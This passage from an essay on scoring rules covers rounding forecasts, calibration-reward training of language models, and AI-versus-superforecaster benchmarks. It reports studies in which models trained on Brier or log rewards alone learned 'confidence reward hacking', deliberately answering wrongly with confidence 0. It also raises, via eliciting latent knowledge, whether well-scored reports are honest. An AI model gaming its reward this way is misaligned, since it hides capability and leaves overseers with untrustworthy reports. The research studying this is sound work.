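| 1/7 | 0.0017 | 2,300 |
| 0.1 | 0.00083 | 4,600 |
| 0.05 | 0.00021 | 18,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.0000083 | 460,000 |

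A scoring rule still pays for the second digit (8 cents in the example) and even the third (less than a tenth of a cent), but the employer can't enforce either one. If she suspects that a forecaster is rounding, she can't confirm it from the outcomes in any realistic time. Nor can she confirm that an agent stopped approximating its credence while its estimate was still off by 0.01.

### When rounding helps

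The figure h²/12 assumes that the forecaster's extra digits are right. Suppose instead that when her reports rise by 1 percentage point within a grid interval, the observed frequency rises by only b points. If b is 1, her digits mean what they say, and if b is 0, they are noise. For a report at distance x from the grid point, the frequency is then bx away. Her unrounded report misses by (1 − b)x and her rounded one by bx, so rounding costs b²x² − (1 − b)²x² = (2b − 1)x², or on average

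(2b − 1)h²/12.

Rounding therefore improves the Brier score whenever b is below one half. A forecaster who gives five decimal places, but whose 5% forecasts come true as often as her 15% forecasts, would score better on a coarser scale. If b is 0.3, rounding lowers her average penalty even though her digits contain information. A reader who knew that b was 0.3 would shrink the digits instead of deleting them.

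Someone who is accurate only to within 0.1 can still convey information by reporting more finely than in tenths. For example, someone torn between 10% and 20% who leans towards 10% can convey that by saying 13%. Suppose the right probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a person's reports typically miss them by 0.1, in either direction. Then b is still about 0.9, and rounding worsens her average score by nearly 80% of h²/12.

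### Smaller steps near 0 and 1

On a grid with points at 5%, 15% and so on, credences of 0.1% and 4% both become 5%, although a fair insurance premium is 40 times higher for a 4% risk than for a 0.1% risk. In the middle of the scale, it hardly matters if 51% and 54% become the same number.

Under the log score, a small error d at probability p lowers the expected score by about d²/(2p(1 − p)), so the same error causes nearly 13 times as much loss at p = 0.02 as at p = 0.5. Equal steps in probability are therefore too coarse near 0 and 1. The standard fix is to use equal steps in the *log-odds*, ln(p/(1 − p)), which means multiplying the odds by the same factor at each step. If each step doubles the odds, the grid runs 50%, 67%, 80%, 89%, 94%, 97%, 98.5% and so on, and mirrors these values below 50%.

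A step of s in log-odds is a step of about p(1 − p)s in probability, so rounding on this grid gives a log regret of about p(1 − p)s²/24. That is never more than s²/96, and no report is 0 or 1. For a credence of 0.001, the evenly spaced grid has a log regret of 0.046, while the doubling grid keeps it below 0.0001. The doubling grid is finer near 0 and 1 than the log score requires, since its regret shrinks there. It also has infinitely many points, so a real form has to stop somewhere, perhaps at 1 in 1,000.

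An employer who pays by the Brier score has less reason to ask for extra digits on small probabilities. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine 50 questions that are coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts perfectly which rare events will happen but knows nothing about the coin tosses has an average penalty of about 0.125. One who knows only that each rare event has a 5% chance, but cuts her penalty on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15, has a lower average penalty of about 0.1.

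Small probabilities are also hard to check. Telling a probability p from p + d takes about 15.4p(1 − p)/d² questions. That is about 1,500 questions to tell 1% from 2%, and about 15,000 to tell 0.1% from 0.2%.

### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

Friedman's team used forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The data set has 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes/no questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date. The team rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its bin and recalculated the Brier scores.

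Friedman and colleagues chose the bins to match the ways analysts talk. Phrases like "we judge that" mean only that something is more likely than not, which makes two bins. Low, moderate and high confidence make three. US guidelines use seven verbal categories, which they tried both as equal bins and with the uneven boundaries that the Director of National Intelligence recommended in 2015. The table gives the average percentage increase in the Brier score per question.

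| Group | Original Brier score | 7 uneven bins | 7 equal bins | 3 bins | 2 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters (top 2%) | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The very large figures for superforecasters come partly from easy questions. If someone says 2% and the event doesn't happen, her penalty is 0.0004. Rounding to two bins turns her 2% into 25%, and the penalty becomes 0.0625, over 150 times as much. The medians are more informative. Superforecasters' penalties rose by a median of 10% with seven equal bins, 55% with three and 142% with two.

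These results fit the arithmetic fairly well. By the h²/12 rule, using seven, three and two bins should add 0.0017, 0.0093 and 0.021 to the score, which is 1.4%, 7.7% and 17% of the median score for all forecasters (0.121). The actual median losses were 1.2%, 7.3% and 22.1%. Superforecasters lost about twice what the rule predicts, probably because so many of their forecasts were close to 0 or 1, and so nearly as far as possible from the midpoint of a bin.

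The results with uneven bins support using smaller steps near 0 and 100%. There are still seven bins, but the outer two cover only 1–5% and 95–99% (plus forecasts of exactly 0 and 100%). This change alone cut the superforecasters' average loss from 40% to 6%, although the wider bins in between made most forecasts worse.

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test of seven equal bins with the log score, after changing forecasts of 0 and 1 to 0.01 and 0.99. Superforecasters' median loss from rounding was 55% in the outermost bins and 0.7% in the middle one. For forecasters as a whole, rounding hurt in the middle five bins but improved the median score in the outer two by 7.5%. Many ordinary forecasters were evidently too confident when they gave extreme probabilities, so rounding a forecast of 1% to 7% helped them.

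### How precise is one forecaster?

Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of bins each person's forecasts could be rounded into without a statistically detectable loss of accuracy. Superforecasters averaged 11.3 bins. An hour of training in probability was associated with about 0.65 more bins and working in a team with about 0.5 more, while education and numeracy made no detectable difference.

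The number of bins measured for a forecaster may depend as much on the size of the sample as on the person, so a result of eleven for superforecasters doesn't show that they have eleven levels of belief. Small losses are undetectable in small samples, so people who make more forecasts will appear more precise, as Friedman and colleagues acknowledge. The average participant made about 485 forecasts. By the rough arithmetic above, that is enough to detect the loss from rounding to three bins (about 410 forecasts) but not to four (about 740). The paper's regression gives about 3.6 bins for a typical participant who wasn't a superforecaster.

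Rounding has other drawbacks as a test. With only a few forecasts, the score jumps up and down as the grid gets coarser, since rounding 0.75 to 0.8 improves the score if the event occurs. Very coarse rounding moves every forecast to 50%, which improves the score of anyone who does worse than chance. An alternative that gives a smoother curve is to add random noise to the log-odds and see how much it takes to worsen the log score.

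But the noise test doesn't measure what it is supposed to, because the expected loss from adding noise depends only on the reports and not on what happened. For example, randomly doubling or halving the odds of a 0.8 forecast (4 to 1) gives 0.889 or 0.667. The average log score falls from −0.223 to −0.262 if the event happens, and from −1.609 to −1.648 if it doesn't, a loss of 0.0385 either way. The two losses are equal for any forecast, because the log scores for "yes" and "no" differ by exactly the log-odds, and noise that averages zero in log-odds leaves the average log-odds unchanged. A careful forecaster and a random number generator that produced the same reports would therefore both pass or both fail. Rounding is cruder, but its effect does depend on whether events given higher probabilities happen more often.

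### Words instead of digits

Friedman and colleagues' test understates the accuracy lost by using verbal categories because it assumes that the reader knows the midpoint of each one. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed internally that the Bay of Pigs invasion had about a 30% chance of success, but in their report to President Kennedy they wrote only that it had "a fair chance". The report's author meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favorable. If he put the chance at 50% or more, the wording alone worsened his expected Brier score by at least 0.04, over four times the average loss from rounding to three bins.

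Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models to turn eleven such expressions into numbers from 0 to 100, ten times each, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and gave similar numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but higher numbers for the rest, including "unlikely". The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. A gap of 14 points worsens the expected score by 0.02, about the same as rounding to two bins.

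The models were more consistent than people in one respect. If "likely" and "unlikely" are opposites, the numbers assigned to them should add up to 100. The totals were about 96 for the models and 85 for people. But people can misread a model's words. When a model calls a side effect "unlikely", a patient will tend to picture a smaller risk than the model would have given as a number.

Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and later asked the same model what number the word meant. The best model, GPT-5.5, missed the original number by 4.5 points on average. An error of that size adds at least 0.002 to the Brier score, slightly more than rounding to seven equal bins would add. Most other large models were off by 5 to 8 points. Four small models missed by more than 25 points, which is worse than ignoring the word and always answering 50.

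### How precise AI forecasts are

Nobody appears to have published results from applying Friedman and colleagues' test to AI forecasts. Designers of forecasting systems do seem to think fine distinctions in probability matter. Ye and colleagues, for example, instruct their models to distinguish 0.6 from 0.7 because "This precision is where forecasting skill lives." Showing that a model can make this distinction takes about 370 resolved questions.

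Some indirect evidence comes from asking a model the same question repeatedly. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), which had models predict whether cancer trials would be completed, repeated runs typically moved a forecast by about 2 percentage points. Random variation adds its variance to the expected Brier score, here 0.0004, which is what rounding to a grid of about 0.07 would cost. The second digit of a single run is therefore mostly noise, though averaging several runs would recover some of it. (One model, DeepSeek, answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials.)

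Ordinary benchmarks are too small to show much about whether digits beyond the first carry information. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 had a Brier score of 0.135 on 334 questions, with a standard error of 0.0097. Rounding o3's forecasts to tenths would raise that score by about a twelfth of the standard error. The paper also cites an estimate that a noisy forecaster would beat a perfect one in 24% of 50-question tournaments.

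Asking about a simulated world avoids the shortage of outcomes, because the simulation can be run many times. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, paused games and a disease simulation, had 24 models forecast what would happen next, and generally replayed each situation 1,000 times with different random seeds. The share of replays in which an event happens is close to its true probability, so they could measure a forecast's squared error directly. For detecting imprecision, a question with 1,000 replays is as informative as 1,000 ordinary questions, so detecting an error of 0.01 near 0.5 takes about 38 questions instead of 38,000.

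Lee and colleagues found much larger errors than that. In a version of the strategy game Civilization, the models' average squared error on questions with probabilities between 5% and 95% was 0.141, so a typical forecast was off by more than 0.35. The forecasts' correlation with the true probabilities was only 0.19, and rounding might well have improved them. The models did better in a city simulator, where 17 of the 24 beat a forecast based on how often similar events happened in other cities. But all the models overestimated the simulator's rare events, giving average forecasts of 5% to 30% for events with an average probability of 1.5%. The models ran on their lowest reasoning settings where possible, so these results may understate what they can do.

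### When the recorded answer is wrong

So far we have assumed that the employer always records the right answer. Paleka and colleagues report error rates of 1–5% when an AI search tool resolves the questions, and people who resolve prediction markets make mistakes too. Even a small error rate changes which small probabilities are worth reporting.

Suppose the employer records the wrong answer with probability η, whatever the question. An agent with credence p should then assign probability η + (1 − 2η)p to a recorded "yes". If η is 0.02 and p is 0.001, this is about 0.021. A strictly proper rule rewards the agent for reporting 0.021, more than 20 times its credence. Paleka and colleagues conclude that errors in the answers stop scoring rules from being strictly proper. One could also say that the rule is still strictly proper, but elicits the agent's credence about what the employer will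 record.

They show that under the log score, crude caution can beat honesty. In their example, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A forecaster who reports them exactly has an average log penalty of ½ + η. Another forecaster clips her reports at t and 1 − t, which is also called *clamping*. Her average penalty is

½ + η − t(1 + 2η) − ln(1 − t),

which is lowest when t = 2η/(1 + 2η). With an error rate of 1%, she should never go below about 2% or above 98%. With an error rate of 5%, the limits are 9% and 91%, and clamping lowers her penalty from 0.550 to 0.545. Reporting η + (1 − 2η)p on every question does better still, at 0.543, but she has to know the error rate to do it.

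These limits are much tighter than the ones designers use to avoid infinite penalties. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, clip forecasts at 0.001 and 0.999 during training. In Paleka and colleagues' example, those limits would be best only if the employer recorded one wrong answer in 2,000.

Errors also make extreme digits harder to check. If 2% of the answers are wrong, events with probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2% are recorded as "yes" about 2.1% and 2.2% of the time. Telling them apart then takes about 340,000 questions instead of 15,000.

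Builders of forecasting bots have found clamping useful. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that 38% of the prize-winning bots in its fall 2025 tournament capped their forecasts, and that these bots tended to score higher than the other winners. The suggested reason is that one misread question or outdated news story can wipe out a season's gains if the bot is nearly certain. Such a mistake is the bot's rather than the employer's, and a bot that allowed for its own chance of misreading the question would honestly hold a less extreme credence.

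## What training on scoring rules does to the probabilities language models state

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities are ordinary machine numbers that a program can print in full, and nothing in the model is like Omega, which can only be approximated.

But a model that reasons before it answers does have a probability that nobody can compute in practice. It writes out an argument, picking each token at random according to those probabilities, and then states a number. On another run it may argue differently and say 0.3 instead of 0.4. To remove the luck, we would have to average its reports over everything it might write:

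P = Σᵣ π(r)q(r),

where π(r) is the probability that the model writes the text r, and q(r) is the number it reports at the end of r. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 16,384 tokens, the number of possible texts has more than 80,000 digits.

The sum has finitely many terms, so P is computable in Turing's sense. In practice an employer can only estimate P by running the model several times and averaging the reports. If the reports have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 25 runs is typically off by 0.02. The spread of the reports also gives a rough estimate of the error, whereas an agent approximating Omega never learns how far off its total is.

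A model's stated probability for the same event can vary widely between runs. When Turtel and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open model with about 120 billion parameters, to forecast news events, single runs had an average Brier score of 0.186. Taking the median of five runs lowered it to 0.179. If the reports scatter evenly around their average, a gain of that size implies a standard deviation of about 0.1. The same calculation gives 0.06 or 0.07 for reports made after training on scoring rules.

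### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Most reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question several times, a program grades the answers, and an update makes the better-graded responses more likely. If a right answer gets 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the model's stated confidence doesn't affect the grade, and the model usually ends up overconfident.

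Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add the Brier score to the grade. Under their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model writes an answer and a confidence q, and receives the same reward as under Wu and colleagues' averaged bets:

a − (q − a)²,

where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model's credence in its answer is p, it expects the most from reporting q = p, and its expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer it considers most likely.

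The reward for being right is essential because a model trained on the Brier score alone can do well by answering badly. If it honestly reports a probability p that its answer is right, its expected score is −p(1 − p), which is −0.21 when p is 0.7 and 0 when p is 0. It can therefore get the best possible score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of 0. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this "confidence reward hacking" and works out which rewards prevent it.

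Their condition follows from the fact that every proper scoring rule has a convex curve G, where G(p) is the expected reward for honestly reporting confidence p. The slope of G at p is the reward for a right answer with confidence p minus the reward for a wrong one. This slope never decreases, so if a right answer with confidence near 0 earns at least as much as a wrong one, G never falls, and an answer that is more likely to be right never has a lower expected reward. RLCR only just meets the condition, since both answers earn 0 at confidence 0. Doubling its Brier term makes G(p) equal to 2p² − p, which is negative for p between 0 and 0.5. Replacing the Brier term with the log score makes G negative below about 0.65. In both cases, the model gets more reward on questions it finds hard by deliberately giving a wrong answer with confidence 0, which earns 0.

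Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with each of these rewards. Using either the Brier score or the log score alone reduced its accuracy to almost zero on all four question sets. The effect of the doubled Brier term varied more between sets. On a reading test with some of the source passages removed, accuracy was 53% on the easy questions and 10% on the hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% for a model rewarded only for correctness. On DeepMath-103K, a set of maths problems of which the model could otherwise solve about 40–50%, accuracy fell to zero. Models that hacked the reward sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. RLCR's own reward kept accuracy within about 2 percentage points of correctness-only training throughout.

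The same work includes strictly proper rewards that penalize exaggeration and understatement unequally. One gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the reported probability. With a credence of 0.7, reporting 0.8 has a regret of 0.022 and reporting 0.6 has a regret of 0.014. Models trained on rewards that penalize exaggeration more were generally less overconfident than models trained on rewards that penalize understatement more. A model that found the best report exactly would report its credence under all of these rewards, so the difference comes from training that stops short of the best report. Training on the example reward also cut accuracy on DeepMath-103K by 30–43%, even though that reward gives the model no reason to answer wrongly.

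Two later papers, *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on maths with RLCR and with a correctness-only reward. Both then tested the models on maths and on other subjects, mostly factual and reading questions.

| Work | Reward | Maths accuracy | Maths Brier score | Other accuracy | Other Brier score |
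|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Lee | Correctness only | 0.666 | 0.31 | 0.472 | 0.47 |
| Lee and Lee | RLCR | 0.660 | 0.17 | 0.510 | 0.26 |
| Wang and colleagues | Correctness only | 0.642 | 0.311 | 0.439 | 0.503 |
| Wang and colleagues | RLCR | 0.653 | 0.144 | 0.440 | 0.311 |

On maths, RLCR roughly halved the Brier score with almost no loss of accuracy. Its confidences were informative, since it scored better than the roughly 0.23 a model would have got by always stating its overall accuracy. On the other subjects, always stating overall accuracy would have scored about 0.25, and neither RLCR model did better.

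### Five rules with the same ideal report

RLCR concerns a model's confidence in its own answers. Turtel and colleagues instead trained GPT-OSS-120B to forecast events, such as whether the US would suspend its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 2026. The model read summaries of news articles published before a cutoff date, reasoned, and gave a probability, which they scored against what happened later. They trained five copies of the model, each with a different strictly proper scoring rule, on 7,076 questions and tested them on 965 others.

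Besides the log, Brier and spherical scores, they used two rules that give unusual weights to the decision thresholds t. Beta(2,8) weights them in proportion to t(1 − t)⁷, which is highest at t = 1/8. Beta(8,8) uses t⁷(1 − t)⁷, which is concentrated around one half.

| Rule used in training | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.110 |
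| Log | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.095 |

All five rules improved the forecasts. Always answering 28.5%, the share of test events that happened, would have given a Brier score of 0.204. In this table, the Brier and log rules each seem to train the model that does best by their own measure. But when Turtel and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds for each of these two rules, the log-trained models had the better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662. The three Brier-trained models ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, so most of the differences among the top four rules could be luck.

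The log score's advantage in calibration held up better. Over the three seeds, the average calibration error was 0.043 with the log score and 0.066 with the Brier score. The difference in the kind of error also held up better. In a statistical model that splits forecasting errors into bias, lack of information and random noise, the Brier-trained forecasts contained more information about which events would happen, and the log-trained ones had less bias and noise. Someone who can average many runs might therefore prefer the Brier-trained model, since averaging removes noise but can't add information.

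The model trained on Beta(8,8) did worst, probably because that rule gives little weight to probabilities near 0 and 1. Fewer than a third of the events happened, so many of the right forecasts were low, and the rule barely rewards a model for telling unlikely events from very unlikely ones. Under Beta(8,8), reporting 0.10 with a credence of 0.01 has a regret of about 0.000003, while reporting 0.59 with a credence of 0.50 has a regret of about 0.011. (The Brier regret is 0.0081 in both cases.) This model also wrote the longest arguments, averaging about 2,700 tokens, compared with about 360 for the model trained on the spherical score. The five models therefore differed in how much they computed as well as in how their reports were graded.

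### Learning by comparing a few forecasts

A strictly proper rule identifies the best of all possible reports, but training compares only the reports the model writes. In Turtel and colleagues' experiment, the model wrote eight forecasts for each question. The update then made each forecast more likely if it scored above the group's average and less likely if it scored below.

Two strictly proper rules can push the model in opposite directions when none of its forecasts is exactly right. Suppose the right probability is 0.055 and the model has written only 0.02 and 0.10. The Brier regrets are 0.0012 and 0.0020, so on average the Brier score favors 0.02. The log regrets are 0.021 and 0.013, so the log score favors 0.10. With enough attempts at every number, both rules would lead the model to 0.055. The actual training had 200 updates of 32 questions each, with one outcome per question.

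The usual training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), also divides each forecast's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Turtel and colleagues left this step out because it changes the scale of the scores. A short calculation shows that the step can remove the incentive to report honestly.

Suppose the eight forecasts are all close to their average m, and consider one of them, q. Under the Brier score, its advantage over the average forecast is about 2(1 − m)(q − m) if the event happens and −2m(q − m) if it doesn't. If the event has probability p, the expected advantage is

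2p(1 − m)(q − m) − 2(1 − p)m(q − m) = 2(p − m)(q − m).

This is positive for forecasts on the same side of m as p, so training moves the model towards p. But the standard deviation of the scores is also proportional to 1 − m if the event happens and to m if it doesn't. Dividing by it cancels those factors and leaves an expected advantage proportional to

p(q − m) − (1 − p)(q − m) = (2p − 1)(q − m).

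Training now raises the forecasts when p is above one half and lowers them when it is below. The model's forecast for an event with a 30% chance should end up near 0, as it would if the employer had penalized the absolute error. In maths training the cancellation is less complete, because one group can contain both right and wrong answers.

Many training recipes also include a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from its original behavior, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Turtel and colleagues dropped this too, because it makes the model balance accuracy against staying close to that behavior. Suppose the untrained model writes 0.9 on 99% of runs and 0.6 on the other 1%, and the right probability is 0.6. Writing 0.9 has a Brier regret of 0.09. If the penalty has weight β, the best policy multiplies the original odds of writing 0.6 by e^(0.09/β). The model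 should then write 0.6 about 99% of the time if β = 0.01, but only about 2% of the time if β = 0.1.

### Numbers the model hardly ever tries

A model can remain overconfident if no scoring rule penalises it. Wang and colleagues asked three models not trained on scoring rules for their confidence in answers to maths problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses gave a number below 0.5, and wrong answers also came with high confidence.

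Reinforcement learning can only score numbers that the model writes. Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal for each number equals the probability that the model writes it, times the gap between the number's expected score and the model's average score. A model that rarely writes the right number is therefore slow to learn it. In the last example, the signal for 0.6 is 0.01 × 0.089, or about 0.0009. If the model wrote 0.6 and 0.9 equally often, the signal would be 0.0225, about 25 times as strong.

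In one study, RLCR lowered Qwen3-8B's calibration error during training without making its confidence better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The model kept stating the same few confidence values, but changed how often it used each until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500 test, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

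Their remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. They have the model attempt each problem 50 times and set the target confidence for each attempt halfway between the model's success rate on that problem and the attempt's own result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, its right answers get a target of 0.8 and its wrong ones 0.3, so the average target across all attempts is still 0.6. Because 61% of the raw targets are exactly 0 or 1, they fine-tune the model on equal numbers of examples for each target. They train it on the target confidences in all the examples, but on the reasoning only in the correct ones.

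Starting from this version improved calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement-learning methods tested. With RLCR, the calibration error fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on maths and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects. The Brier score on other subjects fell from 0.311 to 0.232, slightly better than the score from stating a constant confidence.

They also varied how the models could report their confidence. On maths, models that could use steps of 0.01 or 0.05 had almost the same discrimination (0.863 and 0.861), but the 0.01 steps gave a lower calibration error (0.086 against 0.121). A model limited to "low", "medium" and "high" did worse on both measures, with a discrimination of 0.796 and a calibration error of 0.159.

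Lee and Lee try to reduce overconfidence by having the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. Their method, RL-ARC, subtracts a penalty from the RLCR reward. If the answer is right, the penalty is a multiple of the squared difference between the two confidences. If the answer is wrong, it is a multiple of the squared confidence in the reasoning. This improved Qwen3-8B's Brier score from 0.17 to 0.13 on maths and from 0.26 to 0.23 on other subjects, and accuracy rose slightly.

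But the reward is no longer proper. If both multiples equal λ, a model with credence p in its answer does best by stating a confidence of

p/(1 + λp(1 − p)).

With p = 0.7 and λ = 0.5, for example, the model should state 0.63. Pushing an overconfident model towards lower numbers will improve its scores, so the better results don't show that it learned to report its credence.

### Reading the confidence instead of sampling it

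All these methods have the model write its confidence as text. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that this causes the problem. They measure the effective number of different confidence values a model uses as 1/Σp², where p is the share of its responses that give a particular value and the sum runs over all the values. A model that writes 0.9 half the time and 0.95 the other half scores 2. Every model they trained to write its confidence scored below 10, including the one trained with RLCR.

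Random variation in the sampled number also adds its variance to the expected Brier penalty. The model can avoid this by always writing the same number after the same argument. It could still write different numbers after different arguments, but in practice the models mostly used the same one.

Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO, adds two tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. The model solves the problem, writes a short analysis of what might be wrong with its solution, and then reaches a position reserved for one of the two tokens. A program divides the probability of the high-confidence token at that position by the sum of both tokens' probabilities. If the probabilities are 0.6 for high and 0.2 for low, the confidence is 0.75. The program computes this number to machine precision without sampling a token.

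The readout also changes how the model learns. A reward only shows how well the sampled number scored. The readout varies smoothly with the model's parameters, so the gradient of the squared error shows how to change them to reduce that error, even if the model has never produced the right number. CREDO also uses the readout to improve the answers, giving more weight to attempts whose results differ most from the stated confidence.

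The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on seven sets of maths problems, from one training run per method. "Averaged digits" means a program computed the average of the numbers the model might have written after its argument, instead of sampling one.

| Training and report | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, written number | 0.717 | 0.174 | 0.820 | 0.179 |
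| RLCR, written number | 0.682 | 0.167 | 0.837 | 0.181 |
| RLCR, averaged digits | 0.682 | 0.164 | 0.855 | 0.180 |
| CREDO's readout, trained only by reward | 0.695 | 0.262 | 0.869 | 0.252 |
| Correctness only, separate predictor | 0.702 | 0.106 | 0.902 | 0.111 |
| CREDO | 0.753 | 0.094 | 0.933 | 0.088 |

CREDO did best on every measure and allowed much finer decisions about when to trust the model. Over three training runs, the half of the maths answers with the highest confidence were right 98.6% of the time with CREDO and 95.2% with RLCR.

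The comparison supports Fan and colleagues' complaint about how the training signal reaches RLCR's written number much more strongly than their complaint about the number's random variation. Averaging the digits removes that variation but improved the Brier score by only 0.001, and the same readout trained through the reward alone did worse than RLCR. The separate predictor learns by the log score to estimate whether an ordinary correctness-trained model is right, without influencing that model's answers. It achieved about three quarters of CREDO's improvement in Brier score over RLCR.

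CREDO's target also isn't quite the model's credence in its answer. To reduce noise, Fan and colleagues train the readout towards a mixture, half the result of the attempt and half the average result of all eight attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model solves a problem half the time, but this particular argument justifies a credence of 0.9. By their formula, the readout with the lowest expected loss is

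0.5625 × 0.9 + 0.4375 × 0.5 = 0.725.

They acknowledge this bias and treat the mixture as a practical compromise. In their tests, the mixture gave better Brier scores than the attempt's own result alone.

The readout is exact for a given argument, but the model still samples that argument at random, which is the larger source of randomness. Another run would give a different number, so an employer who wants P still has to average over runs. The tests also covered only models of up to 8 billion parameters, on maths and programming problems that a computer can mark.

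In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) reduce the need for repeated runs by training a model to write several answers with a probability for each. In one medical example, the model gave tuberculosis 0.40, pneumonia 0.30 and bronchitis 0.30. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the probabilities. On a set of diagnostic cases, a list of three answers contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average and took 510 tokens, compared with 0.65 and 1,378 tokens for three separate runs of an RLCR model. However, the first answer on the list was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a single RLCR answer.

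Another approach is to calculate the final probability with a formula. In *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a model looks at one piece of evidence at a time and judges how strongly it supports each outcome. A program then uses Bayes' rule to combine these judgments with a starting probability. This improved most measures of accuracy and calibration compared with asking the model for a forecast from the same evidence. The calculation is exact and repeatable, but its inputs are still sampled from the model.

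### How the best AI forecasters compare with people

The best AI forecasting systems now do about as well as expert human forecasters. They usually combine several models and search for news, so we can't tell from their scores how much training on scoring rules contributed.

ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that the superforecasters led by 0.017 in Brier score, and the institute expected the gap to close around November 2026. By July, several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. For the top system, from Cassi AI, the test of equal accuracy had a p-value of 0.41. This system gathers evidence, has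 an ensemble of models make forecasts, and uses another model to turn their reasoning into a final number.

The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to adjust statistically for differences between the questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new human round for the fall of 2026. Some of the questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters can see the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that by August 11 none of the 527 forecasters tested, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten that price.

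Metaculus competitions avoid the problem of old human forecasts, because people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that in August a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup, and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. (He works with a company that makes one.)

Metaculus also runs a direct match between ten of its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where 0 would be a tie:

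| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). The best individual people were still ahead, with professionals taking the top four places and six of the top ten.

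The match also shows the limits of averaging. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the same professionals. Combining forecasts cancels errors that vary randomly between forecasts, but not errors that most of the bots share.

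## Whether a well-scored report is an honest one

An AI forecaster can score as well as the professionals without reporting its own credences, for example if it has learned to imitate a well-calibrated person. A scoring rule gives an agent a reason to be honest only if the agent has a credence and chooses its report to get the best expected score. People who care about their pay come close to meeting both conditions, but it is much less clear that trained AI systems do.

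Training makes high-scoring reports more likely rather than offering the model a reward for them, and once the model is in use, its reports usually aren't scored. Whether it then reports its credences depends on what it learned to do, which may not be clear from its training scores.

### Learning to say what the examiner would say

The Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) describes a version of this problem. A model predicts what cameras will show, and it may have information that someone has tampered with a camera even though nothing on the screen reveals it. The problem is how to train the model to report such information to people.

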